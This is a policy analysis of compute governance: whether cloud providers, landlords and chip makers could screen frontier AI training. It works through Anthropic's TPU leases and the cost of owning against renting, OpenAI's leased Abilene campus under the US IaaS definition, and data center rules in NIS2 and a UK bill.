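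Heim and colleagues went further and defined "compute provider" to include companies, such as Meta, that supply computing power mainly to themselves. A company could not escape its obligations by calling its usage internal or by saying that it had no customer. This would bring owned facilities within the law, but it would not let outsiders see what happens there. The company would classify its own workloads and report its own violations. Heim and colleagues begin their paper by warning that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable, and that warning applies here too.

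The proposals include several remedies for this conflict of interest. Direct inspection by a regulator is probably the strongest, because it depends least on the company's goodwill, but it regulates the developer itself and has little to do with customer screening. Inspectors would also need to know where the machines are. Order 14110 required companies to report the location and size of any computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking, whether or not they rented it out. That threshold equals 100,000 H100s at a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second each. The 60,000-chip cluster in the table would have stayed below it and still reached 10²⁶ operations in two or three months.

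Whistleblower schemes would work as well in an owned facility as in a rented one, but employees can report a violation only if the law already imposes a duty on the company. Heim and colleagues also suggest rules like those for corporations that run their own banks, but don't say how such rules would apply to a data center. Their idea of making access to advanced chips depend on compliance is more promising, because a developer that owns its facilities still has to buy chips from someone. The chip seller would then be the gatekeeper, but while it knows what it has sold, it generally can't see how the buyer uses the chips.

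Recent work has not closed the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies incompleteness as the main limitation of usage records, because each provider has only its own records and nobody collects them for machines on a developer's premises.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most common objection. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, while European data protection law mainly protects individuals. This reply works well for chip-hours but less well for identity checks, because Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and birth dates of owners and key staff. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, for the view that customer checks are incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. It also questions whether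 cloud companies could legally and profitably monitor the content of customers' work at the required scale. The two earlier proposals avoid the problem of monitoring content because they rely on identity and usage data.

Critics of bank screening often complain about its cost. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim respond that their threshold would affect only a few customers at a few well-resourced providers. This seems right, at least for customers with contracts worth billions of dollars. But Heim and colleagues worry that new obligations could keep smaller cloud companies out of the market and so strengthen the hyperscalers.

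Both papers concede that customers might leave for foreign providers if the United States acted alone. They propose coordinating with other governments and using access to chips as an incentive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes that governments or an international body require large providers to verify heavy users and refuse compute above the threshold to anyone unverified. Common rules would make renting abroad less attractive, but they would not stop a developer from moving to its own facility at home unless they also covered in-house compute.

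Any fixed threshold will become outdated as algorithms improve, which is why Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews. But reviews can't help much once a dangerous model needs no more compute than many ordinary customers use. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters for anyone to run, create a related problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews both proposals, concludes that oversight through providers is necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run these models in many places besides the largest clouds. This criticism mainly concerns the use of finished models, and it does little to weaken the case for monitoring very large training runs.

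A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw the total. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would be hard at the frontier. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten large suppliers. That argument is somewhat weaker now because Anthropic has dozens of compute contracts for ordinary commercial reasons. Providers could compare records, but sharing customer data with competitors may raise antitrust problems, and Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on this.

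*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still treats an information-sharing platform among cloud companies as something the industry would need to create. It also proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year, to check compliance with possible limits on restricted customers. If every provider filed these reports with BIS, officials could add up each customer's totals themselves. But a 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports, and a developer using its own machines would not appear in either.

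## Anthropic's TPU purchases and the cost of owning against renting

Screening through cloud companies would lose much of its value if new hardware made owning accelerators cheaper than renting them. Anthropic, previously a customer of cloud companies, began ordering Google's TPUs by the gigawatt. It rents or leases nearly all of these machines, although news reports in 2025 and 2026 seemed to show a shift to owning. Chip prices explain little of the choice to rent, because cloud companies can buy cheaper chips too.

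### How the TPU deals developed

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and for years outside developers could only rent them through Google's cloud. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. That December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of complete TPU racks from Broadcom, and then another $11 billion. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of the million TPUs from Broadcom and rent the other 600,000 from Google.

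In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its "most significant compute commitment to date", for several more gigawatts of TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports the size of the deal as 3.5 gigawatts, citing a Broadcom securities filing. This capacity will start to arrive in 2027, in addition to the gigawatt Anthropic gets through Google Cloud.

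Broadcom's filings make it hard to tell who pays for the racks. Broadcom names Anthropic when describing the computing capacity but refers only to "a customer" when describing the financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Epoch AI reports that funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion of debt to the vehicle that leases more than one gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic. The lease runs for five years.

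Anthropic has also committed $125.2 billion to a five-year TPU lease, and Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion toward the payments (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). In a third arrangement, a $63 billion deal from October 2026, banks and Blackstone finance another new company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027 (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*).

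Anthropic buys very little outright. Its entire spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 would pay for about 14,000 TPUs at roughly $34,500 each.

### What Anthropic rents and what it leases

Anthropic's largest disclosed contracts are either rentals or chip leases. In a rental, the supplier runs the machines and sells Anthropic computing capacity. In a chip lease, a financing company owns the machines and Anthropic arranges for someone to house and run them.

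| Supplier | Commitment | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $114.5 billion | Cloud rental |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Cloud rental |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Cloud rental |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips |
| Financing companies that buy from Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Chip lease |

The chip lease figure comes from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which relies on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The Nscale and Lambda figure comes from TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The six lines total $637 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the same total for the named contracts in the public prospectus, so the lease figure probably did not change much from the draft.

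Chip leases therefore make up about a quarter of the total. If Anthropic used its right to cancel the SpaceX contracts and saved the whole amount, the leases' share would rise to 31 percent. This is a substantial change for a company that used only clouds until recently. Still, most of the money goes to companies that sell computing, and a screening rule could cover those companies.

Press reports often obscure the difference between owning and renting chips. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) uses the word "buy", but a company can buy capacity without owning the chips.

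### What one TPU costs per year

An owner has to recover the price of the machine over its useful life, pay interest, and cover the building, the electricity and the upkeep:

yearly cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + building + power + upkeep

The first term is the fixed yearly payment that pays off a price P over n years at interest rate r. It applies to a purchase made with borrowed money and, roughly, to a lease whose payments cover the whole price.

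The deals described above supply most of the inputs for a TPU in 2026:

- Price: $34,500. Epoch AI's figure of $34.5 billion covers slightly more than one gigawatt, and Anthropic's October 2025 announcement implies about a million TPUs per gigawatt. The price includes each TPU's share of the racks and network.
- Interest and life: 8.5 percent over five years, with no resale value. Forkast gives this rate for the part of the debt that Broadcom does not guarantee. The yearly payment is about $8,750.
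- Building: $1,900. In December 2025, Hut 8 leased 245 megawatts at a Louisiana campus to Fluidstack for $7 billion over fifteen years, which comes to $1.9 million per megawatt each year.
- Power: $900, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 30 percent extra for cooling and other overhead.
- Staff, repairs and spare parts: $1,000, an assumption equal to about 3 percent of the purchase price.

The total is $12,550 a year. The larger lease provides a rough check on the purchase price. If its $125.2 billion pays for the 3.5 gigawatts Broadcom promised, each gigawatt costs $35.8 billion, close to the figure above.

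SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would pay Google $42 billion to rent 600,000 TPUs of the same model. Over an assumed five years, that is $14,000 per TPU each year, or $1.60 per hour.

For comparison, renting Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, costs about $16 million per megawatt per year in recent deals with Nscale and Lambda, according to the investment research firm 22V Research (2026). The reported Nscale contract in West Virginia works out to almost the same price. Forkast reports a $10 billion, six-year deal for 133 megawatts in Norway, which comes to only $12.5 million per megawatt per year.

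The next table divides these yearly costs by the hours the chips are in use. Utilization here means the share of hours in use, not the share of peak speed a chip reaches while working. The Nvidia columns show cost per kilowatt, which is roughly the power of one TPU.

| Utilization | Hours used per year | Owned TPU | TPU rented from Google | Nvidia, at $16 million per megawatt | Nvidia, at the Norwegian price |
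|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,380 | $2.87 | $3.20 | $3.65 | $2.85 |
| 70% | 6,132 | $2.05 | $2.28 | $2.61 | $2.04 |
| 90% | 7,884 | $1.59 | $1.78 | $2.03 | $1.59 |

Owning a TPU costs about 10 percent less than renting one from Google. The percentage is the same at every level of utilization because frontier developers rent capacity for years and, like owners, pay for it even when it sits idle. CNA reports that about 80 percent of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage.

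Utilization does matter when the alternative is to pay only for the hours used. Owning breaks even when

utilization = yearly cost of owning / (8,760 × hourly rental price)

If a developer could rent TPUs for $1.60 per hour with no minimum commitment, it would have to keep its own TPUs busy about 90 percent of the time for owning to cost no more than renting. Clouds charge more for that flexibility, and at $2.50 per hour the break-even point falls to 57 percent.

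Owning's 10 percent cost advantage is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 400,000 TPUs for $10 billion implies a price of $25,000 each. At that price, owning would cost about $9,900 a year, or 29 percent less than renting. But if the chips were worth nothing after three years instead of five, the original estimate of $12,550 a year would rise to $17,300, or 24 percent more than renting.

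Comparisons with the Nvidia deals are even less certain, because they involve different hardware. If the reported megawatts include cooling, the rent per chip is also higher than the table shows. A developer cannot use either Nvidia price to decide whether to own or rent the same machine.

### Why cheaper chips help both sides

Suppose a cloud company has the same costs as the developer and keeps 20 percent of the rental price as its margin. A TPU that costs $12,550 a year to own would then rent for about $15,700, and the developer could save $3,140 by owning it.

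Now suppose the price of the chip falls by half and the upkeep falls with it. Owning would cost about $7,700 a year. The cloud company would pay the lower price too, so its rent would drop to about $9,600. Owning would still be 20 percent cheaper, but the saving would shrink to $1,920. For a developer that needs a fixed number of chips, cheaper hardware makes it less worthwhile to take on the work of running them itself.

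This assumes that competition forces the cloud company to pass on its savings. If chips are scarce, it may keep prices high for a while, which would give its customers a reason to leave. They would then be leaving because there are too few providers, and the same would be true with ordinary chips.

The condition for short rentals is similar. When both sides have the same yearly costs, owning is cheaper if

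developer's utilization > cloud's utilization × (1 − cloud's margin)

If a cloud keeps its machines busy 90 percent of the time and takes a 20 percent margin, owning is cheaper than renting for any developer that can keep its own machines busy more than 72 percent of the time. This threshold doesn't depend on the price of the chip, so new hardware can change the choice only if it affects clouds and developers differently, for instance because clouds don't stock it.

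### What favors owning

The most obvious incentive to own servers is to avoid the cloud provider's margin. Particle News, an aggregator and so a weak source, reported that this was why Anthropic wanted to operate its own. According to Forlini, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it expects "long-term economic advantages" from its Anthropic Direct program. The size of the margin is unclear. Google probably pays less for a TPU than Anthropic's lessors do, since it designs the chip, so the 10 percent gap calculated above may understate what Google earns.

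Anthropic can also keep its machines busy. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's description of a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". When fewer people use Claude, for example at night, researchers can run experiments on the spare chips. A small laboratory that trains one model a year could not keep a cluster busy this way.

Besides cost, the need for reliable capacity is a reason to leave cloud providers. Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors these rivals could "prioritize their own compute needs". A developer with this worry might pay more for machines that nobody else can claim.

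Unusual cooling or power needs can have the same effect. Dense racks need liquid cooling that many older data centers lack, and some of Anthropic's planned sites will have their own gas plants. A developer that can't wait for a cloud company to build such a site may arrange one itself. But hyperscalers and specialized clouds build them too, so the advantage of arranging one independently may not last.

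### What favors renting

The strongest argument against owning chips is that they may become obsolete quickly, which, as the three-year example shows, could eliminate the whole saving. Long rental contracts carry much of the same risk, because the customer has to keep paying for old machines. Short or cancelable contracts, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, avoid it. Anthropic could leave for better hardware, although SpaceX could also take the capacity back. The rent under the first agreements is $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

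Anthropic also limits the risk by securing buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to Global Data Center Hub. It can then fill a building with whichever of its four families of chips is the best value when construction ends.

Renting also helps when a developer misjudges demand. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past. When that happens, only someone with spare machines can fill the gap, which can be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 to such purchases, after a profit of $974 million in the second. But if Anthropic had owned enough machines for its busiest quarter, it would have had to pay for them in slower quarters too.

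Hyperscalers have better access to capital than Anthropic, whose bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Broadcom had to guarantee most of the debt behind the first set of leased TPUs. In the $63 billion deal, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for too little. According to UA.News, a representative of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips because fewer customers can use them. Specialized hardware can therefore be hard to finance even if it is cheap to run.

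Higher interest adds less to the cost of owning than early obsolescence does. In the calculation above, an increase from 6 to 13 percent would add about $1,600 to the yearly cost of a TPU. Broadcom's loan to Anthropic has a standard rate of 9 percent, which rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash. Every dollar of rent that Anthropic postponed for five years at 9 percent would grow to $1.54, unless the lender converted the debt into shares.

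Anthropic could have bought many of its chips, but it has chosen to keep its cash and lease hardware that others own. At the end of June 2026, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to buy nearly four gigawatts of TPUs at the price used here. Leasing has its own risks, though, and Dina reports that some defaults could make much of the lease debt payable at once.

These considerations roughly balance for a company of Anthropic's size, which helps explain why it both owns and rents. A smaller developer would usually do better to rent, because it has less steady demand and pays more to borrow. Owning makes the most sense for companies like Google and Meta, which can borrow cheaply and have other uses for idle machines. They owned their data centers long before the latest generation of hardware.

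### New kinds of hardware

Most alternatives to GPUs and TPUs have not yet trained a large model. Whether they could weaken customer screening also depends on how their makers offer them.

| Hardware | Training of large models by 2026 | How users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Frontier models | Google uses them itself and rents them out; financing companies lease them |
| Amazon's Trainium | Frontier models | Amazon rents them out through its cloud |
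| Wafer-scale processors | Models with tens of billions of parameters; no known frontier model | Cerebras sells machines and rents out computing |
| Inference-only chips | None, by design | Makers sell them or rent out access |
| Photonic processors | None known | Research systems and a few early sales |
| Analog processors | None known | Research systems and small chips for devices |
| Neuromorphic processors | None known | Mostly research systems that makers share with partners |

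A wafer-scale processor is a single chip the size of a dinner plate, made from a whole silicon wafer that would normally yield dozens of chips. It needs less communication between chips because far more of the computation happens on one piece of silicon. Cerebras, the main manufacturer, has trained language models on its machines and sells the machines to customers, so wafer-scale processors are the most realistic option in this group for a developer to train outside the cloud.

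Inference-only chips, such as those from Groq and Etched, run finished models. Training also requires storing intermediate results and calculating and applying a change to each parameter, and these chips give up some of that ability for speed or lower cost. They can still affect training indirectly, because a developer that moves its chatbot to them frees its GPUs for training. A provider that sees only the GPUs might notice that their workload has changed without knowing why.

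Photonic processors calculate with light, and analog processors use continuous physical quantities such as voltages in place of digital numbers. Both could save a lot of energy, but they introduce small errors into their calculations. A finished model can often tolerate these errors, but they are harder to control in training, because each step builds on the one before and the updates to the parameters are often tiny. Neuromorphic processors imitate the occasional pulses that neurons send, so they are poorly suited to the large, dense calculations in today's language models.

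Even if one of these technologies became good enough for frontier training, developers might not own it. New hardware needs new software and specialist staff, so many customers would prefer to try it through a cloud first. Google and Amazon developed chips that, for a long time, outsiders could use only through their clouds. A developer that switches from Nvidia GPUs to Trainium becomes more dependent on Amazon.

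Chip makers' market shares are therefore weak evidence of who owns the chips. NDTV Profit cites an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025. 22V Research expects Broadcom's chips to make up more than 70 percent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. Both figures are investors' estimates, and the second is a forecast about a company whose plans have changed several times in a year. Even if both are right, some of the Broadcom chips will be TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google, which could still check its customer and measure the computing it sells.

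## OpenAI's leased campus in Abilene, Texas

The first data center campus of OpenAI's Stargate project is in Abilene, in west Texas. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to an Oracle statement in CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle, which leases the buildings from a group of investors. The site therefore involves both a cloud contract and a property lease, which the US proposal of January 2024 would treat very differently. The proposal takes its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) from Executive Order 13984, which remains in force, so a future US rule on cloud customers would probably start from the same definition.

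### Who owns and runs the campus

The site is part of the Lancium Clean Campus. Lancium's role "begins and ends with finding the land and providing the power infrastructure", according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025). The AI infrastructure company Crusoe constructs the buildings. Crusoe (2024) called the first phase "build-to-suit" when it announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. By May 2025, the venture had grown to $15 billion and eight buildings totaling 1.2 gigawatts (Crusoe, 2025). The 2025 announcement doesn't identify the landowner or the tenant.

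A news report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler says that Crusoe and Blue Owl own the Abilene site and that Oracle has a 15-year lease on it. Oracle would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and lease their computing power to OpenAI. That number is consistent with Crusoe's figure of up to 50,000 for each of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and notes that Oracle doesn't operate the facility. Crusoe therefore presumably manages the power and cooling, while Oracle manages the servers.

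Microsoft may once have been a middleman between Oracle and OpenAI. In 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft would take this role because it was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A rule requiring Oracle to identify its customer would then have led Oracle to name Microsoft instead of OpenAI. The 2024 proposal addressed this by treating American resellers as providers too, so Microsoft would have had to check OpenAI.

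OpenAI decided in March 2026 not to expand the campus, and Microsoft took over the project, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). Crusoe is building two more data centers for Microsoft on the same tract, along with a 900-megawatt power plant. The new buildings will bring the total to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts.

Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the original eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, but Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November, so that estimate may be slightly early. With all eight running, the computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts and has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

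### Applying the definition layer by layer

The proposal defines an IaaS product as one that supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers run their own software, and where the customer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware".

Oracle's service meets the definition of IaaS. Its chips provide the processing, and OpenAI runs its own training code on them. The definition includes dedicated, or "bare-metal", servers, so the service qualifies even though one customer uses the whole campus. It also includes "unmanaged" products, for which the provider only has to keep the machines available, so Oracle would be an IaaS provider even if it never touched OpenAI's software. Oracle's duty would mostly end once it had confirmed that OpenAI is American.

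The word "typically" helps keep Oracle within the definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a very similar definition in 2011, but it said without qualification that the customer does not control the underlying infrastructure. Order 13984 added "typically" and "most of". A large customer like OpenAI may choose the network design or decide when to replace faulty machines, and under the looser wording the service still counts as a cloud service.

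The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly undid this flexibility in its introduction to the rule, where it explained that the definition includes all services for which a customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware" and instead pays a third party for access. This wording makes lack of control look more like a requirement than a typical feature. Both passages lead to the same result for Oracle, but they could lead to different results for a customer that owns its servers.

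The landlord, Crusoe's venture, is a harder case, but the definition probably excludes it. The customer has to be able to run software on the product, and an empty hall doesn't allow that. The resources that the definition names are also all things that computers and networks do. If electricity counted, every utility that served a data center would be a cloud provider, and so would Lancium. Someone who wanted to include the venture could still argue that power and cooling are "fundamental computing resources" because servers are useless without them, and that BIS called its definition "expansive".

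Other parts of the proposal support the narrower reading. BIS described IaaS as "servers offered for rent or lease" and excluded domain name registrars because they supply no computing resource. Its low estimate of about 25 affected providers clearly left out the many American companies that rent out data center space.

The same reasoning applies to colocation and wholesale leases. But colocation companies often sell network connections along with the space, and "networks" is on the list. A landlord that carried its tenants' internet traffic might be an IaaS provider for that service. It would then have to identify its foreign network customers, though it would still know little about what their servers were doing.

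### Changing one fact at a time

ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) describes Oracle contracts in which customers pay in advance or supply their own hardware. If OpenAI bought the servers at Abilene and Oracle continued to run them, Oracle could argue that it was only looking after someone else's machines and no longer providing processing. The Department could reply that the definition depends on who manages the hardware, not on who owns it, and that Oracle probably still supplied the storage and the network. Either argument could succeed. If OpenAI ran the servers as well, Oracle would have little left to sell that resembled a cloud service.

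If OpenAI leased the buildings directly from Crusoe's venture and ran its own servers, it would be only a tenant. It has already signed one lease of its own, a 20-year agreement announced in August for a data center in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy will "build, own, and operate" (OpenAI, 2026). The site is planned to have about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly ten times as much as Abilene, and OpenAI wants to use it partly for frontier training. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028.

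It isn't entirely clear who will run the servers in Ohio. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* says SB Energy will operate the data center infrastructure, but *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build and operate an AI facility there. Both could be true if SB Energy runs the building and OpenAI runs the servers, in which case SB Energy probably isn't an IaaS provider. If SB Energy also owned and ran the servers, it would be in Oracle's position.

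At the Ohio site, Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of the leases, up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia could take over a lease or help find a new tenant, according to Data Center Frontier. The chip maker might then help decide who used one of the world's largest AI sites. A property lease to the new tenant would probably also fall outside the 2024 rule.

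A financing company could also own the chips and lease them to OpenAI, much as Anthropic leases its TPUs. This would give OpenAI access to processing hardware for a fee, which sounds like IaaS. But BIS described IaaS customers as people who avoid "the direct maintenance and operating costs" of servers, and a customer that leases bare equipment usually pays those costs itself. An equipment lease therefore probably falls outside the definition, though the word "typically" makes this less certain.

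The last change is to make the tenant foreign. A French laboratory that rented the campus's computing from Oracle would face the proposal's identity checks and training reports. If it leased the buildings from Crusoe's venture and brought its own servers, it would probably avoid both, despite training in the United States. The government might still learn of the lease through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can review some foreign leases near listed military sites, including Dyess Air Force Base at Abilene. Such a review concerns the location and the tenant, and would not require reports on later training runs.

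The table gives the outcome for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Possible provider | Is it IaaS? | Clear or arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle owns the servers and rents them to OpenAI, as at Abilene now | Oracle | Yes | Clear |
| Crusoe's venture leases the buildings to Oracle | Crusoe's venture | Probably not | Arguable, mainly if it also sells network services |
| OpenAI owns the servers and Oracle runs them | Oracle | Uncertain | Arguable |
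| OpenAI leases the buildings and runs its own servers | The landlord | Probably not | Arguable, mainly if it also sells network services |
| A financing company leases chips to OpenAI | The financing company | Probably not | Arguable |
| A foreign company rents computing from Oracle | Oracle | Yes, with full identity checks | Clear |
| A foreign company leases the buildings and brings its own servers | The landlord | Probably not | Arguable, mainly if it also sells network services |

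### Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack

Oracle sells OpenAI a complete product, with chips installed in a working building and people to maintain them. Under its Anthropic Direct program, Anthropic gets these from separate companies, which makes it hard to identify an IaaS provider. The financing company that leases out the chips doesn't run them, while Fluidstack runs the facility but doesn't supply the chips. Hut 8, Fluidstack's landlord in Louisiana, supplies space and power. Each company could plausibly say it doesn't offer a product on which a customer can run software, though Anthropic clearly ends up with one. Fluidstack is the most likely to count as the provider, especially if its staff also manage the servers and the network. If they manage only the power and cooling, Fluidstack is closer to a landlord.

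The proposal barely addresses arrangements that divide a cloud service into parts. Its definition of a transaction includes deals structured to evade the "special measures", the restrictions on foreign accounts linked to hacking, but it has no matching language for deals that avoid the identity checks. A rule against deliberate evasion wouldn't apply to Anthropic in any case, because it has ordinary commercial reasons for splitting up its purchases. To include such sites, a regulator would have to specify which company is responsible when several jointly provide the service.

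Abilene and the Fluidstack sites therefore raise different problems, although both consist of leased buildings full of chips that the developer doesn't own. Abilene clearly has a provider, and the exemption for American customers keeps OpenAI out of the training reports. Removing that exemption might not be enough to bring training at the Fluidstack sites into those reports.

### Two laws that name data centers

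The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to adopt into national law by October 2024, avoids some of this uncertainty by defining a "data centre service" separately from a "cloud computing service". The data centre definition includes structures that house and connect computing equipment, along with their power and environmental controls. A company like Crusoe would easily fit this definition if it leased out a similar campus in Europe.

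Oracle's position would be a little less certain under NIS2, which describes cloud computing as remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A fixed block of chips for one customer is not very elastic or obviously shareable. But the directive's introductory text also lists private clouds, which serve a single organization, so Oracle would probably still count as a cloud provider. The American definition avoids this problem because it doesn't mention elasticity.

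NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Applying the law to a landlord therefore doesn't extend it to an AI developer that runs its own data center, although the developer might be subject to NIS2 because of its other services.

The UK government proposed going further in the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which it introduced in November 2025 and the House of Commons debated at second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would regulate data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own business. A single building the size of those at Abilene, about 103 megawatts, would far exceed both thresholds. Unless Parliament changes these terms, an AI developer that moved its training from a cloud to its own British facility of that size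 would remain under supervision.

Neither law makes landlords screen their tenants. Both deal mainly with security measures and the reporting of serious incidents. NIS2 does require companies that register domain names to collect and verify information about their customers. EU lawmakers could have written a similar duty for data centers but did not. But the two laws show that a regulator can name landlords directly, and the British bill shows that it can include self-owned sites by setting a threshold in megawatts.

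### What a landlord can see

A data center landlord knows its direct tenant very well. Before it borrows billions of dollars to build for one company, its lenders want to know whether that company can pay rent for 15 or 20 years. The landlord also has the door log and the electricity meter, and it can see when large deliveries arrive.

At Abilene, a duty to identify tenants would give a regulator Oracle's name. Crusoe surely knows that OpenAI is the user, as does everyone who follows the industry, but in less public cases a landlord might know only the cloud company that signed the lease. The duty would therefore have to cover the companies that use the tenants' machines, and the landlord would need to find out from the tenants who those companies are.

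Power data is more useful. Epoch AI estimates that one Abilene building has the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. If each H100 has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and runs at 34 percent utilization, the building would need about 27 days to reach Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its computing equipment would use about 66 gigawatt-hours of electricity in that time. All eight buildings together could reach the threshold in a little over three days.

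A landlord could report each time a tenant used that much electricity, but the meter, like a cloud company's invoice, doesn't show what the computing was for. Any tenant able to train a frontier model would cross the threshold every month.

More detailed power readings might help distinguish training from other work. A training run makes thousands of chips calculate and then wait for one another at nearly the same moment, so a building's power use can rise and fall sharply within seconds. The power system operator may notice these swings, but batteries and software that smooth them out to protect the grid also hide the evidence. The landlord usually can't see the other main clue, how much data passes between the servers and the outside world, because the tenant runs the network.

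Crusoe has better data on the Abilene campus's power use than the local utility. It built a gas plant there and combines the plant's output with grid electricity, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026). The utility's meter would show only part of what the campus uses whenever the turbines are running. As more sites generate their own power, regulators will increasingly have to ask operators for a site's total consumption.

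Some of what a landlord could report is already public. Epoch AI followed the construction of each Abilene building through satellite images, company statements and Texas regulatory filings, and an application for an air-pollution permit included blueprints. Requiring landlords to report would add reliable consumption figures and the names of lesser-known tenants. The requirement would be most valuable when a tenant was trying to hide, such as a foreign company leasing a hall through an American subsidiary.

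Extending customer screening to landlords would therefore mostly identify tenants. A regulator trying to find training runs would do better to put the duty on the company that runs the servers, whether or not it sells computing to anyone. Executive Order 14110's duty to report large computing clusters worked roughly this way, and each Abilene building would have exceeded the order's reporting threshold on its own.

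### Objections from the industry

Companies objected to the 2024 rule even though it placed no explicit duty on landlords. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include data centers as well as cloud and web hosting companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the rule, according to the coalition's summary. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) notes that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. Cost matters much more to such companies than to Oracle or Crusoe. A rule aimed at frontier training could use a size threshold to exempt nearly all of them, as the British bill would do for the smallest data centers.

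BSA, a software industry group, asked the Department to clarify what counts as an IaaS product. Its members were concerned about finished software and development platforms, which the definition appeared to exclude, but the request makes as much sense for leased buildings. BSA also asked the Department to carry out the two executive orders through separate rules because they were so different. Separate rules seem right for landlords. Hackers who rent a server for a few days have no use for a 15-year lease, so checking tenants' identities would do little for the original purpose of Order 13984, and the argument for including landlords depends almost entirely on AI training.

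Landlords could also object that the law would hold them responsible for activity they can't see. That is a good reason not to make them report training runs, but a weak objection to reporting a tenant's name and power use, which they already need for billing. Confidentiality is a more serious concern because tenants often want to keep their locations and expansion plans from competitors. Landlords would therefore want assurance that the government would not publish their reports.

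A landlord would be a poor choice to enforce a rule. Crusoe could in principle stop a training run by cutting the power, but that would also shut down anything else running in the building. Its venture has raised $15 billion in debt and equity for a campus with a single tenant. Few landlords in that position would act against their tenant on their own judgment, and their lenders might object if they tried.

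## Cerebras, G42 and customer screening by accelerator makers

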